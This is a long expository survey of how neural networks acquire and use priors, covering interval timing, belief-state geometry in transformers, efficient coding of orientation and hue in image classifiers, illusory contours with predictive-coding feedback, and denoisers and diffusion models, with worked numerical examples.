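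As with the blurred dot, a prior affects estimates only when measurements are noisy. Measurements of time become noisier as intervals get longer, so a Bayesian observer pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range, and more strongly for the long range. An interval of 800 milliseconds belongs to both ranges, so the observer should make its reproduction too short in the short condition and too long in the long one. The monkeys did this, and a Bayesian model also fitted the behaviour of the networks. Sohn and colleagues trained networks with several kinds of noise and found that noise that grew with the interval was key to producing the bias.

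The activity of all the units at any moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Between the two pulses, this point moves along a path that curves during the period when the second pulse might arrive. Sohn and colleagues drew a straight line between the two ends of the curved stretch and projected the activity onto it. Points that are equally spaced along the curve are closer together near the ends of the line than in the middle.

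A half-circle illustrates the effect in exaggerated form. If five intervals from the short range (480, 560, 640, 720 and 800 milliseconds) are spaced evenly along the half-circle, the two outer gaps on the straight line are only about 41% as wide as the two inner ones. If the rest of the network converts the inner gaps into the correct 80 milliseconds, each outer gap becomes about 33 milliseconds. The network then reproduces 480 as about 527 and 800 as about 753, both closer to the mean of 640. The size of this pull toward the mean depends on both the bend and how the network scales the line.

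The position of the activity on this line when the second pulse arrives appears to control how fast the activity moves afterwards, and therefore when the response comes. Sohn and colleagues tested this in the network by pausing it just before the second pulse, moving its activity along the line and letting it continue. When they squeezed the positions towards the middle by 40% or 80%, the responses moved progressively closer to the mean. Shifting all positions by 20% either way made the responses longer or shorter overall. These experiments show that the network uses the position on the line, but they are less direct evidence that the bend causes the bias, because neither straightened the path.

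This looks like a content shift, but only along the direction the network uses to time its response. In the monkeys, the activity moved along the curve at a roughly constant speed, so the full pattern of activity still separated the intervals evenly, and a probe that reads the full pattern might recover the true interval. A sensitivity effect doesn't explain the uneven spacing on the line well, because all the intervals within a range were equally common, so the prior gave no reason to distinguish the middle ones more finely.

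Sohn and colleagues suggest that the prior is stored in the connections between units, which determine the shape of the path that the network's activity follows. The activity carries an estimate that already reflects the prior, so the network does not need a separate representation of the range of intervals.

### Belief states in transformers

Some tasks require a network to update its expectation with every input. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best track the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called the *belief state*.

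One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. Before any token arrives, each state has a probability of 1/3. Each new token changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j = Σᵢ [old belief in state i × P(token and move to j | i)] / P(token)

Suppose the first token is 0. The fixed 0 always produces this token and the random digit produces it half the time, so the fixed 0 is twice as likely to be the source. The posterior after each token becomes the prior for the next one, so the observer now expects a fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 1, it must be the fixed 1, and the observer knows that the next digit is random.

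The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before any token has appeared and after "01". But the two belief states differ, because after "01" the observer also knows that a 0 and then a 1 will follow the random digit. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this information and predict later tokens less accurately.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep it. They trained one on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three possible tokens. They then recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every input sequence and position, and used linear regression to fit a map of the form

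belief ≈ W × activation + c

where the matrix W and the vector c are the same for all inputs. Plotted as points in a triangle, the correct belief states of Mess3 form an intricate fractal, and the mapped activations reproduced it closely.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce the pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting weights. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

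These controls don't show that the network encodes more than its next-token prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 a linear map converts beliefs into next-token predictions and back, so no linear probe can distinguish beliefs from predictions. Shai and colleagues' second process provides better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match, and many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. The distances between encoded beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than those between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the match required activations from all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole belief state. Later computations therefore could not have read all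 of it from one layer.

The network holds the rules of the process and its current belief about the hidden state in different places. The rules are the probabilities of each move and each token. They stay the same for every sequence, and the trained weights store them implicitly. The network has to work out its belief anew for each sequence, so the belief can exist only in the activations. This makes the belief a much better candidate for an explicit representation of an expectation than anything in the cue-combination networks. However, the expectation is about the hidden state and doesn't alter what the network encodes about a token it has received, since the identity of a Mess3 token is never ambiguous.

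### Do transformers use these beliefs?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use the encoded beliefs to make their predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) later tested this in a transformer that encodes a separate belief state for each of several interacting agents. The experimenters replaced the encoded belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions then matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer with the substituted belief almost as closely as they had matched the ideal predictions for the original sequence before the change. Results from mixing the two beliefs in varying proportions suggested that the transformer had learned a general relation between beliefs and predictions rather than memorising particular cases.

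Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six ordinary language models that had not been trained on these processes. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, whose output the language models predicted well. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From the later part of each sequence, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the researchers steered or patched the part of the activations that the probes used, but became substantially worse when they inserted an unrelated belief.

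These results complicate the division between rules in the weights and beliefs in the activations. Balcells and colleagues designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so the language models were probably not trained on them. The weights can hold a general ability to work out such rules, but the particular rules must come from the prompt and affect later predictions through the activations. A prior therefore need not be fully stored in the weights before the input arrives.

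The models did not use all of the information they encoded. In four representative cases, the language model Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a method that considers only the last 4 to 11 letters. For most combinations of model and process, a tuned lens fitted to the correct probabilities extracted better predictions from the activations than the model output.

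## Image classifiers: edge orientation and illusory contours

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones, a regularity that researchers can measure but did not choose. People are correspondingly better at noticing small changes of tilt in nearly horizontal or vertical lines than in oblique ones. An image classifier, a network trained to name the object in a photograph, learns from the same uneven mixture of edges. Its labels contain nothing about orientation, so any trace of the mixture in its activations is a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

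### Efficient coding

*Efficient coding* is the hypothesis that a sensory system uses its limited resources to convey as much information as possible about the inputs it usually receives. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) derives what this implies for N noisy neurons that jointly encode a quantity s, such as the orientation of an edge. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred value. The neurons can be packed more densely around some values than others, with narrower responses where they are dense, and some can fire more strongly than others. N and the neurons' average total firing rate, R, are fixed. If d(s) is the density of neurons around s and g(s) is how strongly they fire, the best achievable precision at s is proportional to d(s)² × g(s).

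Ganguli and Simoncelli maximise the average logarithm of this precision, where each value of s counts in proportion to its probability p(s). The logarithm makes returns diminish: one more neuron at s adds about 2/d(s), so it helps less where neurons are already dense. At the optimum, moving a neuron from one value to another can't improve the average, so p(s)/d(s) must be the same everywhere. The density of neurons is therefore proportional to how common each value is. All neurons turn out to fire equally strongly. The discrimination threshold, which is the smallest difference an observer can reliably detect, is inversely proportional to the square root of the precision:

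threshold(s) ∝ 1 / (N × √R × p(s))

Doubling a feature's frequency therefore halves its threshold. If vertical edges are twice as common as edges at 45 degrees, an observer who needs a 2-degree tilt to notice a change at 45 degrees should need only 1 degree near vertical.

Ganguli and Simoncelli compared their formulas with measurements of human thresholds and animal neurons for five quantities, including orientation and the pitch of sounds. The match was good, although they had to fit the overall scale of each curve. In four sets of recordings, the predictions explained between 40% and 69% of the variation in how broadly neurons respond. The evidence is weaker for the speed of moving images, because it is hard to measure how often each speed occurs in nature, and the researchers inferred these frequencies from the thresholds.

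They also suggest that such a population stores a prior implicitly, because more of its neurons respond to the common values.

### Orientation in trained classifiers

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, looked for this pattern in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two were convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the third was a vision transformer. The test images were patches of parallel stripes that faded out towards the edges. The researchers calculated how much each layer's activations would change if the stripes rotated very slightly:

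sensitivity at angle θ = sum over all units of (change in activation per degree)²

If a layer had two units whose activations changed by 0.3 and 0.4 per degree, its sensitivity would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Doubling both changes would raise the sensitivity to 1. If the activations had a fixed amount of noise, the threshold would be inversely proportional to the square root of the sensitivity, so this increase would halve the threshold. The classifiers have no such noise, so the measure describes how widely the network spaces its representations, not how many errors it makes.

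All three networks were most sensitive near the horizontal and vertical, and the pattern was stronger in deeper layers. It was absent from untrained copies. It also disappeared when Benjamin and colleagues shuffled the trained weights, so the sizes of the weights do not explain it.

They then retrained some of the networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. If the pattern came only from the images, the peaks in sensitivity should also have shifted by 45 degrees. The networks did become more sensitive to oblique angles and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical ones, but they kept some of the original preference. Benjamin and colleagues traced a preference of this kind to a step in some architectures that pools activations from overlapping regions of a rectangular grid. This inductive bias had not appeared in the untrained copies, so without retraining, the researchers would have attributed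 the whole effect to the photographs.

Colour is a cleaner test than orientation because the grid gives no hue an advantage. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match. They used a single network for each result and, because of the cost, did not retrain the transformer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is less uncertain, because changing the image statistics changed the sensitivity. This is good evidence for a sensitivity effect, but not for a content shift.

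### Why training favours common features

Efficient coding usually assumes a limit, such as too few neurons or too much noise. The classifiers have no noise when they process an image, and some of their layers have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the limit comes from learning. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Features that vary a lot across the training images tend to cause more of the error, so the network learns them first. If training stops before it has learned the rest equally well, it remains more sensitive to the common ones.

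They demonstrated this with a network that only has to reproduce its input image and does so by multiplying it by a matrix. A perfect solution exists, which is to leave the image unchanged, so the task itself gives no reason to neglect rare features. The analysis splits the images into components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary from image to image. The network multiplies each component by a factor σ, which starts near 0 and reaches 1 when the network reproduces the component fully. With a single layer, the factor grows according to

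dσ/dt = λ × (1 − σ), so that σ(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) if it starts at 0

where λ is larger for components that vary more. Suppose λ is 2 for one component and 1 for another. After one unit of training time, their factors are 0.86 and 0.63. Sensitivity is the square of the factor, so it is about 0.75 for the first component and 0.40 for the second. After five units of time, both factors exceed 0.99 and the difference has almost vanished. Extra layers make the growth S-shaped, so a component that varies little stays near zero for longer.

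The learning speed depends on a feature's variance, not directly on its frequency. A feature present in a fraction p of images has variance p(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when the feature is rare. But a feature present in 99% of images has the same low variance as one present in 1%.

A feature's usefulness also matters, because a classifier does not learn a feature unrelated to the labels, however common it is. Common features might also have an advantage only because the training set contains more information about their labels. To rule this out, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle. The most common angles occurred three times as often as the rarest. The researchers randomly removed labels, more often for common angles, until every angle provided the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to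 the common angles, so frequency has an effect of its own. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the equations for linear networks do not strictly apply to nonlinear ones, but this experiment suggests that nonlinear networks have the same preference.

### Does the effect survive longer training?

In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) object that Benjamin and colleagues found efficient coding only under restricted conditions. They describe the network as fully connected and trained to reconstruct images, and point out that the effect faded once training converged.

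This is true of the network that reproduces its input, where the fading follows directly from the equation, but not of the ImageNet classifiers, which learned to recognise objects and still showed the effect after standard training. Even a fully trained classifier need not have uniform sensitivity, because in the equations for learning from labels, σ approaches a value that depends on how useful the component is for predicting the label, rather than approaching 1.

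The objection matters for explaining why classifiers prefer horizontal and vertical edges. If unfinished learning were the only cause, the preference should weaken as training continues, and researchers could test this by measuring it at intervals.

Jeon and colleagues built a model with a lasting limit on its capacity. An encoder compresses a 32 × 32 image of stripes into a code of five numbers, and a generator turns a code back into an image. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images paired with their codes from generated images paired with the random codes that produced them. The encoder and generator learn to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable and to reproduce the original images. The random codes are spread evenly over a fixed range, which pushes the encoder to spread the codes of real images evenly too, so common angles should take up more of the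 range. Most stripes in training were close to horizontal or vertical, and the encoder's sensitivity peaked at these angles, closely following their frequency.

More recently, in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) used efficient coding to train an 11-layer network without labels, one layer at a time. Each layer kept only the combinations of features that varied most across natural images. To test whether the last layer had learned anything recognisable, they showed people images that strongly activated one of its channels and asked which of two other groups of images matched. People chose correctly 87% of the time for the network trained on 10,000 images, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a conventional classifier trained on the full ImageNet set. The study did not measure orientation thresholds, but its results suggest that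 keeping the most variable features can produce useful representations well beyond simple edges.

### Errors towards and away from the common value

A network that encodes common angles more finely may also make systematic errors when estimating an angle. Jeon and colleagues draw on an explanation by Wei and Stocker (2015), in which the direction of the error depends on whether noise enters before or after the encoding.

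Suppose that lines between 0 and 20 degrees are twice as common, per degree, as lines further from 0. If the noise is in the image, it might rotate a line by 10 degrees in either direction before the network encodes it. A line that now appears at 20 degrees was originally at 10 or 30. Since 10 is twice as likely, the best estimate is (2 × 10 + 1 × 30) / 3, or about 16.7 degrees. This is an *attractive bias*, an error towards the more common orientations, like the one for the blurred dot.

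Suppose instead that the image is clear but the noise affects the code. An efficient code gives common angles more room, say 2 units per degree up to 20 degrees and 1 unit per degree beyond. A line at 20 degrees has the code 40. Noise of 10 units in either direction changes this to 30 or 50, which correspond to 15 and 30 degrees. The average is 22.5 degrees, further from 0 than the true angle. This *repulsive bias* arises because the same amount of noise covers more degrees on the side where the code is coarse. The prior does not correct the bias, because it is flat when measured in code units: angles that are twice as common get twice as much room, so every unit is equally likely to be used.

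Jeon and colleagues' model showed both biases. When they added noise to the images, the reconstructed stripes moved towards the horizontal or vertical. When they added noise to the code for stripes at 27 degrees, the average decoded angle moved away from the nearer of the two, and more noise made it move further. They say the model reproduces this change in the bias's direction spontaneously. That is somewhat generous for the repulsion, since they added the noise to the trained model themselves and averaged many decoded samples.

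The evidence on repulsion in people is more mixed. In *Efficient Coding in Visual Working Memory Accounts for Stimulus-Specific Variations in Recall*, people's reports of remembered angles were biased away from horizontal and vertical. This bias weakened after they had seen many lines whose angles did not follow the usual distribution, as one would expect if the code adapts to its input. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* reports a small repulsion close to vertical, surrounded by a considerably larger attraction. A noisy experiment might detect only the attraction, so repulsion and attraction need not come from two kinds of noise.

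A sensitivity effect alone can thus cause a network to err away from the common value, without any shift in what it first encoded.

### Closure

Some images leave out part of an object, and an observer can use a prior to complete it. People who see only the three corners of a triangle usually perceive a whole triangle, even if most of each side is missing. In some displays, people even see a faint edge, called an *illusory contour*, where the page is blank. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century called the tendency to complete figures *closure* and considered it innate. It could instead be learned, because the edges of real objects sometimes disappear in photographs and a viewer who assumes that they continue will usually be right.

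Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, tested this idea on Inception, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They used complete triangles, sets of three corners aligned to suggest a triangle, and sets of the same corners individually rotated so that they no longer did. They then compared the activations in the layer before the output:

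closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.8 to the complete triangle and the disordered corners have 0.5, closure is the difference, 0.3. The complete triangle always had a different rotation and position from the corners it was compared with, so overlapping pixels could not explain positive closure. Kim and colleagues also varied how much of each side was missing, from 50% to 95%.

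In the trained classifier, closure increased steadily as the gaps became smaller. Networks with the same architecture but different training gave different results:

| Training | Closure |
|---|---|
| Photographs with correct labels | Clear, and stronger with smaller gaps |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | Weaker |
| No training | Weaker |
| Photographs with scrambled pixels | None |
| White noise | None |

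The untrained network's score shows that the architecture contributes some closure. In a smaller experiment that supports this, Kim and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks to distinguish three kinds of object. Both did so equally well, but only the convolutional ones showed closure. The full effect also needed training on natural images. The results for shuffled labels suggest that the structure of the images is enough for some closure, and that learning real categories adds more.

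Closure also depended on layer depth. In Inception, it was weaker in the shallower of the layers tested. In a small convolutional network, it appeared only in the layer before the output, where each unit can receive information from the whole image.

These results seemed to contradict a 2018 study by Baker and colleagues, which concluded that convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours. They trained the last layer of a classifier to distinguish fat rectangles from thin ones, then added random noise to displays that only suggested a rectangle. Noise along the missing edges affects people's answers, but it did not affect the network's. Kim and colleagues reply that this method identifies which pixels influence the answer but does not examine the network's internal representations.

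Both findings could be correct. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues, 2021) points out that the similarity Kim and colleagues measured might come from the corners rather than from the contours between them. The differences in rotation rule out a simple match between individual corners, but a network could still register that three corners face one another, as they do in a triangle, without representing any lines between them. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training on photographs changes how a network represents incomplete shapes, but only weak evidence that the network fills in the missing edges.

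### Feedback and illusory contours

Pang and colleagues built a network whose representations they could turn back into images. It has three encoding layers and a set of feedback connections through which each higher layer predicts the activations of the layer below. This arrangement is called *predictive coding*. The input image stays fixed while the network updates its activations repeatedly:

new activation = β × (signal from below) + λ × (prediction from above) + (1 − β − λ) × (old activation) − α × (correction)

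The last term adjusts a layer so that it predicts the layer below more accurately. If that term were absent and the two incoming signals stayed constant, the activation would settle at

(β × signal from below + λ × prediction from above) / (β + λ)

With Pang and colleagues' values, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, a unit that receives no input from below and a prediction of 1 from above would settle at 1/3. The formula matches the one for combining two cues, with β and λ in place of the precisions. Unlike precisions, β and λ are fixed, so the rule itself doesn't give the prediction more weight when the image is noisy.

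The network first learned to reconstruct small natural photographs. It then learned to distinguish squares from groups of four discs, each missing a wedge that faced in a random direction. In the final test, all four wedges faced inwards, an arrangement in which people see an illusory square. In the control, all four faced outwards. The network had seen neither arrangement in training.

Before any feedback, the network gave both arrangements almost no probability of being a square. After 100 updates, the average probability was 0.48 for the inward arrangement and 0.20 for the outward one. Feedback made the answer "square" more likely for both arrangements, so only the difference of 0.28 is evidence of an illusion. Networks without feedback gave either arrangement a probability of at most 0.003 of being a square, even when they had about as many weights as the network with feedback.

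The reconstructed images are better evidence that the effect reaches the perceptual representation. The area between the discs was uniform in the input, but in the image reconstructed from the first encoding layer, the inside of the illusory square differed in brightness from the outside by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference for a real square was much larger, at 0.3 to 0.6, but the illusory difference was still 5 to 10 times larger than for the controls and in the direction that people report.

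When Pang and colleagues set λ to zero, the illusion disappeared, although the final step of the reconstruction was unchanged. The connections used to make the reconstruction therefore did not add the square by themselves, and the feedback must have altered the first layer's activations. This is a faint content shift, because the early representation contains a trace of a square that is not in the image.

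The illusion required pretraining on natural photographs in this set-up. Networks trained only on squares and cut-out discs treated the inward and outward arrangements alike. Networks pretrained on photographs, with no training on the shapes, already showed the difference in brightness, though for this test the researchers chose values of β, λ and α that favoured the illusion. The networks therefore learned something from photographs that they did not learn from the simple shapes, but other varied images might have worked too. The illusion also appeared when Pang and colleagues added feedback to VGG, a deeper network that had never trained on the shapes, but it faded after further updates.

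### Does feedback make a prior explicit?

A network without feedback has only implicit knowledge that edges usually continue. Pang and colleagues' network stores the same kind of knowledge in its weights, but it also computes an activation in a higher layer that can act as an expectation about the current image. The top layer's activation feeds both the classifier and the prediction sent to the layer below. Because more than one computation can use this activation, it is closer to an explicit representation in Shea's sense. However, it represents what the current image probably contains, not the general rule that edges continue.

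The two designs are more alike than they look. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) note that any recurrent network run for a finite time can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network, with a separate copy of each layer for every time step. In the unrolled version of Pang and colleagues' network, the first layer's later copies come after the top layer's first copy, so the expectation enters at an early layer but a late time step. Whether this counts as late addition depends on which copy of the first layer is treated as the encoding. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still recommend recurrence, partly because it can bring priors into visual processing through expectation and attention.

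*Neural networks rely on top-down representations under conditions of uncertainty* (Kular, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies when a recurrent network draws on such expectations. The researchers trained a multilayer network on a perceptual decision task in which one stimulus appeared more often than the others, and varied both the uncertainty of the stimuli and the number of alternatives. Linear probes identified the expected stimulus most accurately in all conditions. Under high uncertainty, it became easier to decode from the final layer, especially when there were many alternatives. Kular and colleagues interpret this as a strong influence of higher layers on lower ones. Relying more on the prior under uncertainty is consistent with Bayes' rule, but a probe on the final layer cannot show that higher layers influenced lower ones.

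Reducing the feedback is a more direct test. *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while attenuating bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a three-layer network that had to reproduce one of six inputs, either with all six equally common or with one more common than the rest. With the uneven mixture, every layer encoded more information about the common input, which is again a sensitivity effect. Weakening the feedback from the final layer strengthened the common input's representation throughout the network, at the expense of the rare ones, which suggests that feedback was not the source of the preference. Kular, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while regulating bias in recurrent neural networks*, suggest that feedback also protects the processing of rare inputs from the uneven statistics of training.

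This is compatible with the illusory square, because the two networks learned different things. Kular and colleagues' network had to reproduce the rare inputs as well as the common one, so training discouraged too strong a preference. In Pang and colleagues' network, feedback from layers that had learned to reconstruct whole photographs pushed earlier layers towards complete shapes. Even there, the correction term worked against the prior, since setting α to zero made the square in the reconstruction brighter or darker than before, and increasing α weakened the illusion.

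## Image denoisers: a prior that can be computed

The image classifiers acquired their priors as a by-product of learning to name objects. A denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, depends on its prior much more directly. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the network can remove the noise well only if its weights reflect which images are likely.

### The denoising identity

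Suppose that every pixel of a clean image x receives independent, bell-shaped noise with variance σ², and call the result y. The estimate of x with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the posterior, written E[x | y]. Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961) showed how to get this estimate from p(y), the density of noisy images:

best estimate = y + σ² × gradient of log p(y)

The gradient has one number for each pixel, and together these numbers give the direction in which to change the image to raise its log density fastest.

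Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, include a proof, which is short for a single pixel. The density p(y) adds up, over every clean value x, the prior probability of x times the height of the noise curve at y − x. The slope of that curve with respect to y is its height times (x − y)/σ². Differentiating p(y) and dividing by p(y) therefore averages (x − y)/σ² over the posterior:

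gradient of log p(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

Rearranging this gives the identity.

We can check this with the blurred dot. Its prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, so measurements follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The log density is −y²/4 plus a constant, and its gradient is −y/2. For a measurement of 2, the gradient is −1 and the estimate is 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1. With a noise variance of 3, the gradient is −0.5 and the estimate is 2 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5. Both estimates match the earlier ones.

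Researchers can also use the identity in reverse to measure a denoiser's prior from its inputs and outputs alone, even though nobody explicitly specified that prior. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the best estimate, so subtracting its input from its output and dividing by σ² gives the gradient, which is called the *score*.

### From denoiser to image generator

A denoiser given pure noise returns a blur, because the best estimate averages all the images that could have been obscured by that noise. A *diffusion model* produces a sharp image by applying a denoiser many times in small steps. In Kadkhodaie and colleagues' version, each step moves the image 1% of the way towards the denoiser's output and then adds a little fresh noise. The noise level falls by about 0.1% per step, so it takes about 3,000 steps to fall from 1 to a final level of 0.05.

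The process starts from random pixels, which depict no real object, so the image it produces is a sample from the network's prior.

### Memorisation and generalisation

That prior might be just a list of the training images, since such a list gives the lowest possible training error. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a model that fully minimised its training loss would reproduce its training data exactly.

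Suppose the training set contains only two dots, at 0 and 3, and the network receives a measurement of 2 with a noise variance of 0.1. A perfectly trained network would output almost exactly 3, the nearer training example. A network that had learned the bell curve with variance 1 would output 2/1.1, or about 1.82.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested which of these happens with images by training pairs of denoisers on 80 × 80 pixel photographs of faces. The two networks in a pair shared no training images, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates beforehand. The training sets ranged from 1 to 100,000 images per network. Each network was a *UNet*, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through three encoder blocks, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it through three decoder blocks. It had 7.6 million weights and did not receive the noise level as an input.

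Both networks in a pair then generated an image from the same starting noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared the two results by cosine similarity, the measure used earlier for closure, and compared each result with the most similar image in that network's own training set. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced one of its training images almost exactly. With 1,000, the results resembled a training image but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any image in either training set.

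The denoising errors changed in the same way. A network trained on one image denoised that image well and others badly, while a network trained on 100,000 did equally well on its training images and new ones. Photographs of bedrooms gave similar results, as did a smaller convolutional network with 21 layers and 700,000 weights that did not shrink the image. The agreement between the two networks was not perfect. In one example, their images diverged about halfway through the process and ended as different faces.

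With enough data, the prior hardly depends on which photographs the network saw. It could still be inaccurate, because two networks with the same inductive bias can make the same mistakes. It also may not have come entirely from the data. The networks shared an architecture and a training procedure as well as the general statistics of faces, and any of these could have produced the agreement.

### Shrinkage in an adapted basis

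To separate learning from inductive bias, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the network treats a single image. A denoiser can describe an image as a weighted sum of patterns, called a *basis*, and multiply each pattern's weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1. If a pattern has weight c in the clean image, the best factor is

λ = c² / (c² + σ²)

This has the same form as the weight w for the blurred dot, and the average squared error remaining is λσ² per pattern. If σ² is 1 and one pattern captures the whole image, with c² = 10, the remaining error is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a different basis spreads the same image over ten patterns, each with c² = 1, the error is 10 × 0.5 = 5. A good denoiser therefore needs patterns that capture each image in as few terms as possible, and the best patterns differ from one image to the next. A real denoiser also has to estimate c, since its only input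 is the noisy image.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the network's patterns by measuring how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the resulting table, the *Jacobian*, which rescales them without otherwise changing them. The values of λ are the scaling factors. For faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours and across the smooth regions of the image. They call these patterns a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*.

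Photographs might favour such waves, or the network might be disposed to use them whatever it learns from. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained networks on images for which waves are not the best choice:

- **Discs.** The images showed a single disc and varied in only five ways: its horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes everything else. The network found those five but also kept some waves along the disc's edge and across the background, which let noise through.
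- **One face.** The training set was a single photograph at different intensities, so one pattern would have been enough. The network again kept additional waves.
- **Shuffled faces.** The researchers rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, in the same way for every face. An ideal denoiser would do as well as on normal faces, since it could undo the shuffling, denoise the face and shuffle it again. The network did much worse.

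The single face is the most informative case because the network could not have learned a general preference for waves from training data with no variety. The preference must have come from the architecture or the training procedure. The shuffled faces suggest a related bias towards treating neighbouring pixels as connected.

The networks also learned from the data despite these biases. They found the five correct patterns for the discs, and their patterns for shuffled faces still followed facial features once the researchers unshuffled the pixels. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which a basis of this kind is known to be nearly optimal, the networks' errors fell with the noise at close to the best possible rate. The inductive bias probably helps with photographs for the same reason. But nobody knows the ideal denoiser for photographs, so these tests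 cannot show how much of the prior for faces was learned and how much was built in.

### Built-in and learned locality

A denoiser can generalise without such waves. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a UNet with a transformer that used the same amount of computation. The transformer's Jacobian showed no such waves, yet when both networks were trained on only 1,000 or 10,000 images, the transformer had a smaller gap between its performance on training images and on new ones.

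An and colleagues found a different regularity in the transformer. As the number of training images rose from 10 to 100,000, its attention became more local, meaning that each position drew mostly on nearby positions. This locality looks at least partly learned, since the same architecture developed it only when it had enough data, so "inductive bias", as An and colleagues call it, is a poor label.

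Building in locality by restricting the first six layers to small windows narrowed the performance gap on all six datasets. It also improved the generated images when the network was trained on 10,000 images, but with 100,000 their quality was about the same or slightly worse. A built-in restriction can apparently take the place of a regularity that the network would otherwise need more data to learn.

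Researchers disagree about the source of locality in convolutional networks too. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Kamb and Ganguli (2025) calculated the best denoiser that uses only local information and treats all positions alike. Its outputs, which are mosaics of patches from the training images, closely match those of trained convolutional networks. This suggests that the locality comes from the architecture, but the data may also contribute. The best linear denoiser, which depends only on the statistics of the data, is similarly local, and the survey reports that adding locality derived from the data makes Kamb and Ganguli's predictions more accurate.

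*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists smoothness, linearity and the effects of early training as other candidates besides locality. Comparing architectures would help tell them apart, but *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) studies only UNets because such comparisons are hard to control.

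### The probability of an image

The score indicates which small changes would make an image more probable, but not how probable the image is. If the training images fell into two groups with nothing in between, a network could learn the score within each group perfectly and still not encode which group was more common.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, solved this problem by using the noise level. Adding noise spreads the two groups out until they merge, which makes them comparable. Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the negative log probability of an image at a given noise level. One training objective, ordinary denoising, fixed how this value changes with the pixels, and a second fixed how it changes with the noise variance. At very high noise, the density is almost a bell curve with a known formula,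 which sets the overall scale. The trained network computed the probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with more than three hours for an ordinary denoiser.

Guth and colleagues repeated the test with non-overlapping training sets of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Two networks trained on few images gave the same picture very different probabilities, but with 100,000 training images each, the probabilities were nearly equal. The researchers note that the networks could still share an error, though the high probabilities both gave to new photographs suggest that any such error is small.

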